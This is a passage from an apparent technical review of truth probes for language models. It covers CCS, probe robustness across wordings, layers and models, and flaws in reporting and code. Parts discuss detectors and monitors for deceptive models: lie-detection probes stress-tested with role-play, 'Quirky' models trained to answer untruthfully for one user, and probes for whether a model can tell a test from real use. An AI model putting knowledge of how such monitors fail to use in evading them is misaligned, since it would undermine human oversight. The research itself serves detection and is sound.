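With the original statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on this model. Haller and colleagues summarise the fall as the slope of a line relating AUROC to average perplexity, which was −0.64 for P(True) and about −0.45 for the linear and non-linear probes. The non-linear probe also became less accurate on the other three datasets, most steeply on MMLU.

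The representation degraded even on questions the model could answer. For the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, the slope for the non-linear probe was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all the questions.

The translation result shows that perplexity is not the whole explanation, because French text can have very low perplexity for a model that still separates true from false statements less well in French.

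### Are larger models more robust?

Larger models did not generally do better in these experiments. The table gives the non-linear probe's slopes for seven of the ten models, and a more negative slope means a steeper fall.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
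| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |

The largest Llama model has by far the steepest slopes. With P(True), however, the slope is flatter for the 70B model than for the 8B model on three of the four datasets.

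But these slopes are difficult to compare between models. Haller and colleagues describe them as standardised, but if they had standardised both variables within each model and dataset, each slope would equal a correlation and could not go below −1. A slope of −5.30 is possible only if that model's perplexity varied over a small part of the scale. If AUROC falls by 0.2 in two models, while perplexity rises by 10 in one and by 50 in the other, the first model's slope is five times as steep. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so the measure may exaggerate how brittle the 70B model is.

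A flat slope can be misleading as well, because a probe that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison because its AUROC started at 0.59. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. That could mean the representation is very robust, but a probe stuck at chance would have the same slope.

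The comparison between subjects has a similar weakness. Haller and colleagues found that probes were not more robust on subjects with lower perplexity, which the training data presumably covers better. For example, the slope was −1.80 for US history and −0.20 for electrical engineering. But the initial AUROC was only 0.64 for electrical engineering, compared with 0.81 for US history, and the history texts were more than ten times as long. More training data on a subject might therefore still improve robustness.

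### Does refitting identify the cause?

Haller and colleagues found that refitted probes did as well on negated statements as on plain ones. They therefore attribute the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported on negated statements to the trained probe, not to the model's representation.

The refitted result does not fully support this. Suppose a model represents only whether "The earth orbits the sun" is true and ignores any "not". A probe trained only on negated statements could use this feature with the sign reversed and be just as accurate as before, even though the model does not represent whether the negated sentence is true. A researcher could rule this out by training one probe on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, or by comparing the directions of the two separately trained probes. If the directions are similar, both may represent truth, but if they are nearly opposite,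 the probes are probably ignoring the "not".

A probe can also fail after refitting for more than one reason. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements, then took the activations for the altered statements from the same layer. A model might need more layers to make sense of misspelt words, in which case the information about truth would still exist but in a later layer. Random edits can also change the facts, for instance by altering a number or a name. P(True) fell as well, and because it depends on the model's final output, this is some evidence against the first explanation, but not against the second.

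For typos, word order and translation, the evidence that the model changes is therefore stronger than a single refitted probe would provide, but it is not conclusive. Ordinary prompt changes may do much less damage. On CommonClaim, for example, refitted supervised probes were equally accurate with all three prompt wordings.

### Changing the labels and keeping the text

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite experiment, in which only the probe changes. The researchers changed which training statements counted as true but kept the test statements the same, so the model's representation of the test statements could not have changed.

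The statements were about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Besides true and false statements, the probes' training data included fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and synthetic ones with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models had probably encountered many of the fictional names in their own training, but not the synthetic ones.

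The baseline probe learned to separate true statements from everything else. The researchers then moved one group of statements, such as the synthetic ones, into the "true" class and trained the probe again. They measured stability by counting retractions, the true test statements that the baseline probe classified as true but the new probe did not. The table gives retractions as a percentage of all true test statements, added up across models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

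| Training items moved into the "true" class | City locations | Medical uses | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional statements | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The baseline probe classified only about 70% of the true word meanings as true. The probe trained with synthetic statements dropped the "true" label from 47% of those.

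Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity predicts stability, because unfamiliar synthetic statements caused more retractions than familiar fictional ones in every domain. The positions of the activations suggest a more direct explanation. Synthetic statements lay fairly close to true and false ones, while fictional statements formed a separate group. Adding a nearby group to the "true" class forces the boundary through the region that contains the facts, whereas adding a distant group can disturb the boundary less. Familiarity may explain these positions, but the experiment does not separate the effects of familiarity and position. For cities, random vectors caused almost as many retractions as synthetic statements, so familiarity explains little of the instability there.

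The researchers also tested the models' answers by putting 100 of the relabelled statements into the prompt. Synthetic statements again caused more retractions than fictional ones, but the order of the domains reversed. Retractions after synthetic statements were most common for cities (36.3%) and least common for word meanings (21.4%). Probes can therefore be stable on a subject where the model's answers are not.

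The probing result shows that a probe can depend heavily on its training set even when the representation stays fixed. Training on ordinary true and false statements leaves part of the probe's boundary undetermined. This can affect transfer between wordings, because a new wording can produce activations in a region that the training data didn't cover.

### Separating format from content

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, provides a clear case of a probe learning prompt format. Researchers have looked for this ability with linear probes that separate benchmark questions from users' requests. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, so a probe can separate the two by recognising the layout.

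In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separately varied the purpose and format of prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Benchmark questions came from MMLU, the science test ARC and the mathematics set GSM8K. Ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and another language model rewrote suitable ones in benchmark format. For tests in a conversational format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark.

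The standard probe learned to separate the original benchmark questions from the original requests. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of text, so format no longer indicated purpose. The table shows the percentage of each kind that each probe classified as a test at layer 24.

| Training | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | Ordinary requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
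| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified almost everything by its format. Neither length nor formal style explains this. Devbunova matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and requests, and when requests were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. Some rewritten requests had accidentally included answers, but removing these raised the error from between 55% and 70% to about 94%. The standard probe made nearly the same errors in every layer reported.

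The paired probe's low error is weaker evidence that it detects the purpose of a text. Its training data included many requests in benchmark format, and it was tested only on new examples of the same kind, whereas the standard probe's training data included none. The texts came from few sources, so the paired probe could have learned to recognise each source, for example by the style of the model that rewrote the requests.

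Devbunova also found that both probes classified all 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, which adds to this doubt. These prompts come from tests too, so the paired probe did not recognise a new kind of test. The model may not represent them as tests either, in which case the probe would be right about the model. Testing the paired probe on a format or source left out of its training would be a better check, because the probe could not then succeed by memorising the sources.

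### Evidence that separates the probe from the model

A probe's success on a wording left out of training is better evidence that the model represents information similarly across wordings than a good score after refitting. If a single fixed direction works on many new wordings, the model must represent the relevant information in a similar way each time. Jayabahu's fixed probe, for example, worked on all 14 new wordings.

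When a probe trained on one wording fails on another, refitting it helps only if the new training data can separate truth from the likely alternatives. Checking more than one layer and comparing the old and new directions also helps. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports almost perpendicular directions for bare statements and requests for a judgement, which is consistent with truth changing direction between wordings.

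Role-play makes the two explanations especially hard to separate, because it can change what a model treats as true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight existing lie-detection probes followed the facts or the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers had the same character prompt, because a probe can't tell those answers apart by recognising the character.

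Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts. Devbunova's paired training applies this idea to format, and the paraphrase-invariance term in VINC-S has a related aim and needs no labels. Both approaches can remove only the features that someone has thought to vary. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did well on new topics because the training set covered several, but it contained hardly any negations, and the good scores did not reveal this problem.

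## Do results hold at other layers and in other models?

Probe results often hold across the middle layers of a model, but they are less reliable at the last layer and differ widely between models.

A probe may do worse on another model because that model never learned the answers, whereas switching layers within one model does not change what it has learned. Comparing CCS with a supervised probe on the same activations therefore helps to show whether poor accuracy comes from missing information or from a failure of CCS.

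### Layer sweeps

Burns and colleagues trained CCS and supervised probes at every second layer of all six models, one dataset at a time, and averaged the accuracies. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better in the middle of the network than at the end. They take this as evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output, because the last layer is closest to the output and should otherwise have worked best. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that in GPT-J, CCS did only very slightly better in the middle.

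Roger found that, within UnifiedQA's encoder, CCS was most accurate at the last layer. In T5 and UnifiedQA, the encoder's last layer is in the middle of the whole network, so the two results are compatible.

Farquhar and colleagues mostly used layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 but also tried others. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy did not depend much on the layer, although layer 30 was often a good choice. CRC-TPC and k-means did as well as CCS or better. With a prompt that stated Alice's opinion, the probes predicted that opinion instead of the correct answer at every layer tested.

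Moving the probe to another layer would therefore not have avoided the error. Results can agree across layers, as they can across seeds, because the same wrong feature is prominent each time.

### Adding text after the answer

Roger tested what happens when more text follows the answer, so that the last token is no longer part of the answer. If the activations represent whether a statement is true, a probe should also detect this a few words later.

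Roger tested three suffixes: a full stop, a confirmation ("That's right!") and a request for a judgement ("Mark for this question:"). The tests used the last layer and the layer eight places earlier in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and in UnifiedQA's encoder, which has 22. In GPT-J, the full stop made no difference, but the two longer suffixes made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. CCS was more accurate with these suffixes at the earlier layer, although without them it was about equally accurate at both layers. In UnifiedQA, no suffix changed CCS's accuracy at either layer.

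Roger offers a speculative explanation. GPT-J's earlier layers build up abstract features, such as whether a statement is true, and its last layers use these to predict the next token. Features that do not help with that prediction may disappear along the way. A suffix changes which token comes next, so truth may stop being useful at the last position. UnifiedQA's encoder instead supplies the decoder with information about the whole input, so abstract features should be most available at its last layer.

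Two details do not fit this account well. A supervised probe still worked at GPT-J's last layer with the longer suffixes, which Roger could not explain. The information was therefore still present, though it may have become less prominent, which would be enough to make CCS fail. Also, the right continuation of "Mark for this question:" depends on whether the answer was correct, so truth should have remained useful for predicting it, at least if GPT-J can mark answers.

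An experiment by Burns and colleagues supports the idea that next-token prediction is part of the problem. They used DeBERTa, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so its last position has no special role in prediction. They put the answer word before the review, as in "The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment", and took the activation at the end of the review. CCS was 93.7% accurate on Amazon reviews, about the same as with the answer at the end. A method based on the model's outputs at the last token reached only 71.6%. The experiment covered only one dataset, and sentiment is easy to detect.

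Even a full stop is not always harmless, as CRC-TPC's drop to chance on statements about cities showed.

### False context and later layers

Later layers can also be more sensitive to false statements in the prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models either correct or incorrect worked examples and decoded predictions from intermediate layers. The correct and incorrect examples had similar effects at early layers, but the predictions diverged sharply at what they call a critical layer.

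Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found something similar with supervised probes at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They put five worked examples before MMLU exam questions. The probes were almost equally accurate whether all five examples were correct or the last three were wrong.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They created the Quirky Models, which answer truthfully for "Alice" but not for "Bob". Middle-layer probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts. Probes on later layers behaved less predictably on Bob's prompts.

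The last layer again contained the information, but a probe trained on Alice's prompts did not reliably find it. A new probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at that layer, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts.

### Rules for choosing a layer

Early layers contain little information about truth, and later ones generalise unpredictably. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose taking the *earliest informative layer*. They train a probe on every layer and count layer l as informative if

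AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

where AUROC_max is the score of the best layer. Suppose that the best layer scores 0.90. Its lead over chance is 0.40, and 95% of this is 0.38, so a layer needs at least 0.88 to qualify. If layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 score 0.70, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.88, the rule selects layer 12. If no layer qualifies, Mallen and colleagues take the middle one. This can happen only if every layer scores below 0.5, because the best layer otherwise meets its own threshold.

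The rule requires correct labels for validation questions like those used in training, but not for the questions on which the probe will finally be used, such as Bob's hard questions. It therefore suits cases where people can check easy questions but not hard ones. CCS already uses labels to choose the sign, and this second use weakens the claim that the method needs none.

Bao and colleagues also use labels, but they do not need to train a probe first. For each layer, they divide the variance between the true and false classes by the variance within each class. The layer with the highest ratio separates the classes best. For example, if true statements average 3 along some direction and false ones average −3, the variance between the classes is 9. The ratio is then 9 if the variance within each class is 1, but only 1 if the variance within each class is 9.

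This ratio was highest about two fifths of the way through the network in both Llama-3.1-8B (layer 12 of 32) and Llama-3.1-70B (layer 33 of 80). Farquhar and colleagues used a layer at about the same relative depth in Chinchilla. Using a fixed relative depth would require no labels for a new model, but Llama-2-7B had a clear peak only for Spanish–English translations, and other researchers choose very different depths. For example, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) place their ordinary probes 80% of the way through.

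### CCS in six models

The table shows the average accuracies from Burns and colleagues. "Further training" means training after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. MNLI is a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The last column is CCS's lead over 50% divided by the supervised probe's lead. In GPT-J, for example, CCS is 11.7 points above 50% and the supervised probe is 28.1 points above, which gives 42%.

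| Model | Type | Further training | CCS | Supervised probe | CCS lead as a share of supervised lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Decoder only | None | 61.7% | 78.1% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | Encoder only | MNLI | 62.1% | 79.8% | 41% |
| T5 | Encoder and decoder | None | 71.5% | 84.6% | 62% |
| T0 | Encoder and decoder | Many tasks, including nine of the ten test datasets | 77.6% | 90.5% | 68% |
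| DeBERTa | Encoder only | MNLI | 78.5% | 86.1% | 79% |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder and decoder | Question answering | 82.1% | 89.8% | 81% |

CCS accuracy varies by about 20 points between models and supervised accuracy by about 12, so some of the variation in CCS probably reflects how much linearly readable information about the answers the activations contain. But CCS also finds a larger share of that information in some models than in others. Its accuracy above chance is about two fifths of the supervised probe's in GPT-J and RoBERTa, and about four fifths in DeBERTa and UnifiedQA.

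The table cannot show which property of the models causes the differences in accuracy, because the models differ in several ways at once. Architecture alone does not explain the results, since RoBERTa and DeBERTa are both encoder-only models with further training on MNLI, yet their CCS accuracies are 16 points apart. Size alone does not explain them either, since CCS is more accurate on DeBERTa, which has fewer than 2 billion parameters, than on GPT-J, which has 6 billion, or T5, which has 11 billion. GPT-J is the only decoder-only model, so the table cannot separate the effect of its architecture from that of its size or training data.

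The comparison between T5 and UnifiedQA is the most informative, because the two models have the same architecture and size. CCS accuracy is 10.6 points higher in UnifiedQA than in T5, and supervised accuracy is 5.2 points higher. Roger suggests that CCS works well in UnifiedQA because its training prepared it for tasks like these. That training could have made it better at the questions, made truth more prominent, or both.

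T0 had the most exposure to the test data, including some of the test questions. Its calibrated answers were 90.5% accurate, the same as the supervised probe, but CCS was 13 points less accurate. So exposure to a dataset may help a model answer questions without making the answers equally easy to find with CCS.

Burns and colleagues used decoder activations for T0 but encoder activations for T5 and UnifiedQA, which also complicates this comparison. The ranking depends on the training data as well. When they trained CCS on all ten datasets together, accuracy in T0 rose to 84.8%, the same as in UnifiedQA.

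### CCS in models that predict the next token

GPT-J's low score matters because many widely used language models are also autoregressive, meaning they generate text by predicting one token after another. In the 2023 workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated why CCS does poorly in such models. They improved its performance by replicating changes that Belrose and Mallen had made earlier that year, and also studied the effect of adding several worked examples to the prompt. The improvement suggests that CCS does not have to do poorly in autoregressive models.

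Results from other autoregressive models support this, but only for some tasks. CCS did well on review sentiment in Chinchilla and Llama-2-7b, but it was much less accurate on COPA and RTE in Llama-2-7b. Good performance on sentiment is therefore only weak evidence that CCS works well in a model generally.

Mallen and colleagues tested CCS on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. As in EleutherAI's tests of VINC-S, they trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and scored them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

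gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts set the floor, with an average AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the correct answers. A probe trained with correct answers on Alice's prompts set the ceiling, with an average of 0.87. The table shows the average gap recovered at the earliest informative layer.

| Method | Training questions | Gap recovered |
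|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CRC-TPC | All | 36% |
| CCS | All | 15% |

The 54% for CCS corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and the 15% to about 0.58. Because CCS needs no labels for training, someone could train it on every available question, including Bob's hard ones, but here that made it much worse. A likely reason is that mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts, and easy and hard questions, adds prominent features unrelated to the correct answer. Selecting simple and trustworthy questions may therefore matter more than having many.

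### Larger and newer models

Newer models may represent truth more consistently, but most of the evidence for this comes from supervised probes. Those probes can show what a model represents, but not whether CCS would find it. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, CCS found the wrong feature in both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

Bao and colleagues trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. They used four types of probe, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes scored an AUROC above 0.5.

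| Model | Base version | Chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, the four types of probe gave almost the same results. Bao and colleagues therefore argue that the language model, not the probing method, caused the failure on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann reported. Their objection to blaming the probe alone is fair, since the same training statements produced probes that transferred in some models but not in others.

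Size alone does not explain the pattern, and the data and methods used to train a model probably matter too. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in LLaMA 30b, an older model that is larger than three of the four sizes in the table, and Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B.

The criterion for success is also very weak, because an AUROC of 0.51 would count. A score below 0.5 does not always mean that the model lacks the information, since a probe that ignores "not" would also score below 0.5. Llama-2-7B had no clear best layer for most topics, so its probes might have done better at another layer.

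Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes could create an apparent truth direction by themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, then trained and tested the probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This check complements the random probe by testing whether training the language model matters.

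### Rankings of methods across models

Even if accuracy differs between models, the same method might be best in all of them. *From Signals to Transfer* tested this for supervised probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. It compared 19 kinds of probe input in five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The inputs included activations, output probabilities and attention patterns (how strongly the model connects each token to earlier ones).

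When training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple probe inputs such as a single activation or an average of activations were competitive in every model. Joining the activations from all layers did not always help. Linear probes did about as well as more complex ones on these inputs, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for reasonable performance.

The ranking was less stable when probes trained on short benchmark questions were applied to factual claims in longer texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. In Qwen-3-8B, probes based on compressed summaries of the internal signals were among the best methods. In Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, methods that needed no training were often as good or better. An input that worked on one subject could be close to chance on another. Comparing methods in one model may therefore not identify the best method for another.

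### Moving a probe to another model

So far, each model has had its own probe. Someone who has carefully checked a probe on one model might want to reuse it on another, particularly if labels are unavailable for the second model. An ordinary probe won't work on the second model, because the coordinates of the two models' activations don't correspond. Bakker and Louizos tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of coordinates, and the probes scored at chance.

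They instead describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For a text x and an anchor aᵢ, with activations h(x) and h(aᵢ), the new coordinate is

rᵢ(x) = arccos[ h(x) · h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) ]

Suppose one model represents a text as (2, 1) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are about 27 and 63 degrees. Another model might have the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, with the text at (−1, 2) and the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles are the same, so a probe trained on them would give the same answer in both models.

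Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to choose a layer. Probes on a single layer, selected using labelled data from the original model, were not consistently better.

In the main tests, each model in turn was the target, and the others supplied the probes. Bakker and Louizos chose among these probes by checking how well each one worked on the remaining models. They call this step calibration, and it uses no labels from the target. The table compares the AUROCs of calibrated probes with those of probes trained on the target itself. Both kinds of probe use angles.

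| Task | Trained on the target | Calibrated transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option, SciQ (science questions) | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct mathematics solution, MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The probes for the correct option use the activation just before the model answers a two-option question. The loss on TruthfulQA came mainly from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that dataset. A probe trained on this model worked well on it, but probes from every other model scored near chance. More generally, probes transferred worse to models that answered fewer questions correctly.

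The transferred probes may partly detect which option the model is about to choose, which could explain this pattern. Probes trained to predict that choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.983. A probe for the chosen option would also appear to detect the correct one in a model that is usually right, but it would score near chance in a model that is right only half the time. If this explanation is correct, high transfer scores on MMLU and SciQ are weak evidence of a shared representation of truth.

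The test of model size has the same ambiguity. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.948 on MMLU when applied to a 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer in the other direction was near chance. But even a probe trained on the small model reached only 0.682 on that model, so the small model's activations also contained less usable information about the correct option.

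Bakker and Louizos also tested a minimal prompt. The AUROC of calibrated transfer changed by only about 0.01, while probes trained and used on the same model lost more. The difference may arise partly because calibration selects the most transferable of several probes. That would still be a practical advantage, because the selection requires no labels from the target.

Probes can transfer successfully to a model on one task but fail on another. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model outside the original group, transferred probes for the correct option averaged 0.944. A transferred probe for correct mathematics solutions scored only 0.524, although probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785. Unlike the other models in the mathematics test, GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its internal components, known as experts. Bakker and Louizos suggest this may have contributed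 to the failure, but the model also differs from the others in its training.

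## What do published accuracy figures hide about this variation?

Most published accuracy figures for probes show only one source of variation. Burns and colleagues report the spread across templates but not across seeds, while Farquhar and colleagues show every seed but usually only one template. Readers therefore can't easily compare two figures unless they know how the researchers selected and averaged their runs.

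### One set of results, several summaries

Suppose a researcher trains a separate probe for each combination of three templates and four seeds. The table gives invented accuracies in per cent.

| Template | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 17.3 |
| B | 88 | 88 | 52 | 52 | 70 | 18.0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

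The mean of all twelve accuracies is 70%, but no probe scored between 60% and 88%. If the researcher reports only the most accurate seed for each template, the mean rises to 79.3%, and the three probes close to chance disappear from the results.

The total variance, which is the average squared distance from 70, is about 275. It is the sum of the average variance within templates and the variance of the template means:

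(300 + 324 + 0)/3 + (10² + 0² + 10²)/3 ≈ 208 + 67 ≈ 275

About three quarters of the variance therefore comes from the seeds. A paper that averaged over seeds first would report a template spread of 8.2 points (the square root of 67) and omit the larger variation due to seeds.

| Summary | Value | What a reader cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all probes | 70 | Whether most probes scored about 70% or split into good and bad ones |
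| Mean of the best seeds | 79.3 | That three probes scored close to chance |
| Template means | 80, 70, 60 | That only template C gave the same result every time |
| Template spread | 8.2 | That the seed mattered more than the template |
| Total standard deviation | 16.6 | Whether the seeds or the templates caused it |
| Worst probe | 50 | That five of the twelve probes scored at least 88% |

Running a single seed would be no better, because template A is the best and C is the worst with seed 1, but the order reverses with seed 4.

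### What the CCS papers report

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times, keep the run with the lowest loss, and average its accuracy over templates. The standard deviations in their tables describe how that run's accuracy varies across templates, so a reader cannot tell whether the other nine runs did equally well. This is a reasonable way to evaluate the procedure, because someone without labels could also train ten probes and keep the one with the lowest loss. But the probe selected from another ten runs might have a different accuracy, and measuring that variation would require repeating the procedure several times.

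Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 seeds to learn how robust the methods are overall, and they note that this differs from the earlier practice. Their plots show the full distribution of accuracies, which matters when the results fall into two groups. In the experiment where Alice avoids the answer "company", almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice. An average would have suggested a mediocre probe, and a single selected run would have shown only one of the two outcomes.

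Schouten and Bloem summarise their 30 seeds in two ways that give different impressions. For the entailment bank set at the full stop, the median is 93% and the minimum is 48%, which suggests that most runs were very good and a few failed completely. The mean and standard deviation for the same runs are 82 ± 16, which might suggest that most runs scored near 82%. Two standard deviations above that mean would be 114%, which is impossible.

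The conference checklist included in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns against this kind of symmetric error bar. Under the checklist, authors should also state which sources of variability their error bars capture, such as initialisation or the split between training and test data.

Results reported for "CCS" come from different training settings. Burns and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, which shrinks θ during training, while Farquhar and colleagues used none. They also drew the starting direction from different distributions, and Farquhar and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for Chinchilla. Some of the difference between their results may come from these settings rather than the models or prompts.

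### Which datasets count

Researchers often leave out datasets on which a probe is unlikely to work. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached 90% accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues used three of the ten datasets from Burns and colleagues, and excluded the rest for legal reasons or because the original results were poor.

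Such filters are reasonable because a label-free probe's failure is little evidence against the method when a probe trained with labels also fails. But the resulting averages apply only to datasets that pass the filter, and someone without labels cannot check whether a new dataset would pass. The filters also tend to remove the datasets on which seeds disagree most.

Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that each answer was correct equally often. This is a less obvious form of selection, and it also requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that imbalanced training data can impair CCS and similar methods.

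A probe is more likely to find something other than truth when "Yes" is correct for most of the texts, because truth then produces less variance in the activations. Suppose truth adds 1 to a coordinate of the activation and falsehood subtracts 1. The variance of this coordinate among the "Yes" texts is 1 if "Yes" is correct half of the time, but only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if "Yes" is correct 90% of the time.

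### Training data and test loss

The main accuracies in the paper by Burns and colleagues come from test questions, but the histogram in its first figure comes from training questions. The histogram shows the probabilities that a CCS probe on UnifiedQA gave to COPA questions. The original caption did not identify these as training questions, and Burns agreed to correct it after Roger pointed out the omission.

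When Roger redrew the histogram with test questions, an extra peak appeared around 0.5. The probe often gave both texts in a pair a high probability, or both a low one, so the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ was near 0.5. COPA has only 300 training questions, while the activations have 1,024 coordinates, so the probe could easily overfit.

Burns replied that the distinction between training and test data is not essential for a method that needs no labels, since someone who wants answers to difficult questions can include those questions in the training data. This is a fair defence of training on the questions of interest. But the histogram is still not evidence that the probe has found truth, because a probe that has found tone or any other feature could produce the same two peaks.

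The paper also reports no test loss, which Roger found was sometimes worse than the 0.2 of a constant guess. High accuracy can hide this. Suppose that a probe outputs 0.99 for a true "Yes" text and 0.90 for the false "No" text. The two losses are

consistency loss = (0.99 + 0.90 − 1)² ≈ 0.79

confidence loss = 0.90² = 0.81

The total loss is 1.60, but p̃ is 0.545, so the answer is still "Yes". If 15% of the pairs look like this and the rest have a loss of 0.01, the average loss is about 0.25, even though every answer is correct. The probe then classifies well, but its outputs can't be used as probabilities. Burns considers accuracy much more important than loss, which is reasonable for someone who only needs a yes or no.

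Roger also found that removing weight decay made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing papers that used different amounts of weight decay.

Farquhar and colleagues' supervised ceiling is the *training* accuracy of logistic regression. A supervised probe with enough coordinates can fit its training labels even if the activations contain no information about the answers. Their finding that logistic regression solved DBpedia with T5-11B is therefore weaker evidence of linearly represented topics than it seems. The topics may still have been represented linearly, since Burns and colleagues measured an average supervised test accuracy of 84.6% for T5 over their ten datasets.

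### Bugs in the first public code

Roger warns that both early releases of the CCS code, a GitHub repository and a zip file, contained major bugs. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, which is unsigned and undated, lists them. In the repository, the linear probe had no sigmoid, so its outputs were not limited to values between 0 and 1. A missing indentation also broke the training loop until someone fixed it.

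The repository code did not rescale the activations by default. According to the list, this matters a lot with even slight regularisation, such as weight decay. A penalty on the length of θ has more effect when the activations are small, because θ then has to be longer to produce confident probabilities.

These bugs probably affected attempts to reproduce the results more than the published results, since Roger identifies the zip file as the code behind the experiments. For GPT-J, however, the code in the zip file wrongly added a space and an end-of-text marker to each input. If the published results used this setting, the GPT-J probes used the marker's activation instead of the answer's. This could have contributed to the low accuracy on GPT-J, because CCS on that model is sensitive to text after the answer.

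Another criticism on the list is that the code normalises the activations before separating training questions from test questions. This lets the test texts influence the means, but it does not reveal their labels. A mean over 1,000 questions will also usually be close to a mean over the 600 used for training, so the effect on accuracy is probably small.

Roger still found high accuracy on UnifiedQA with corrected code, so the bugs do not explain the main result. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues, including Roger, published CCS-Lib, a maintained package. It offers the original method and a version with a different training algorithm, so researchers who use it should report which one they ran.

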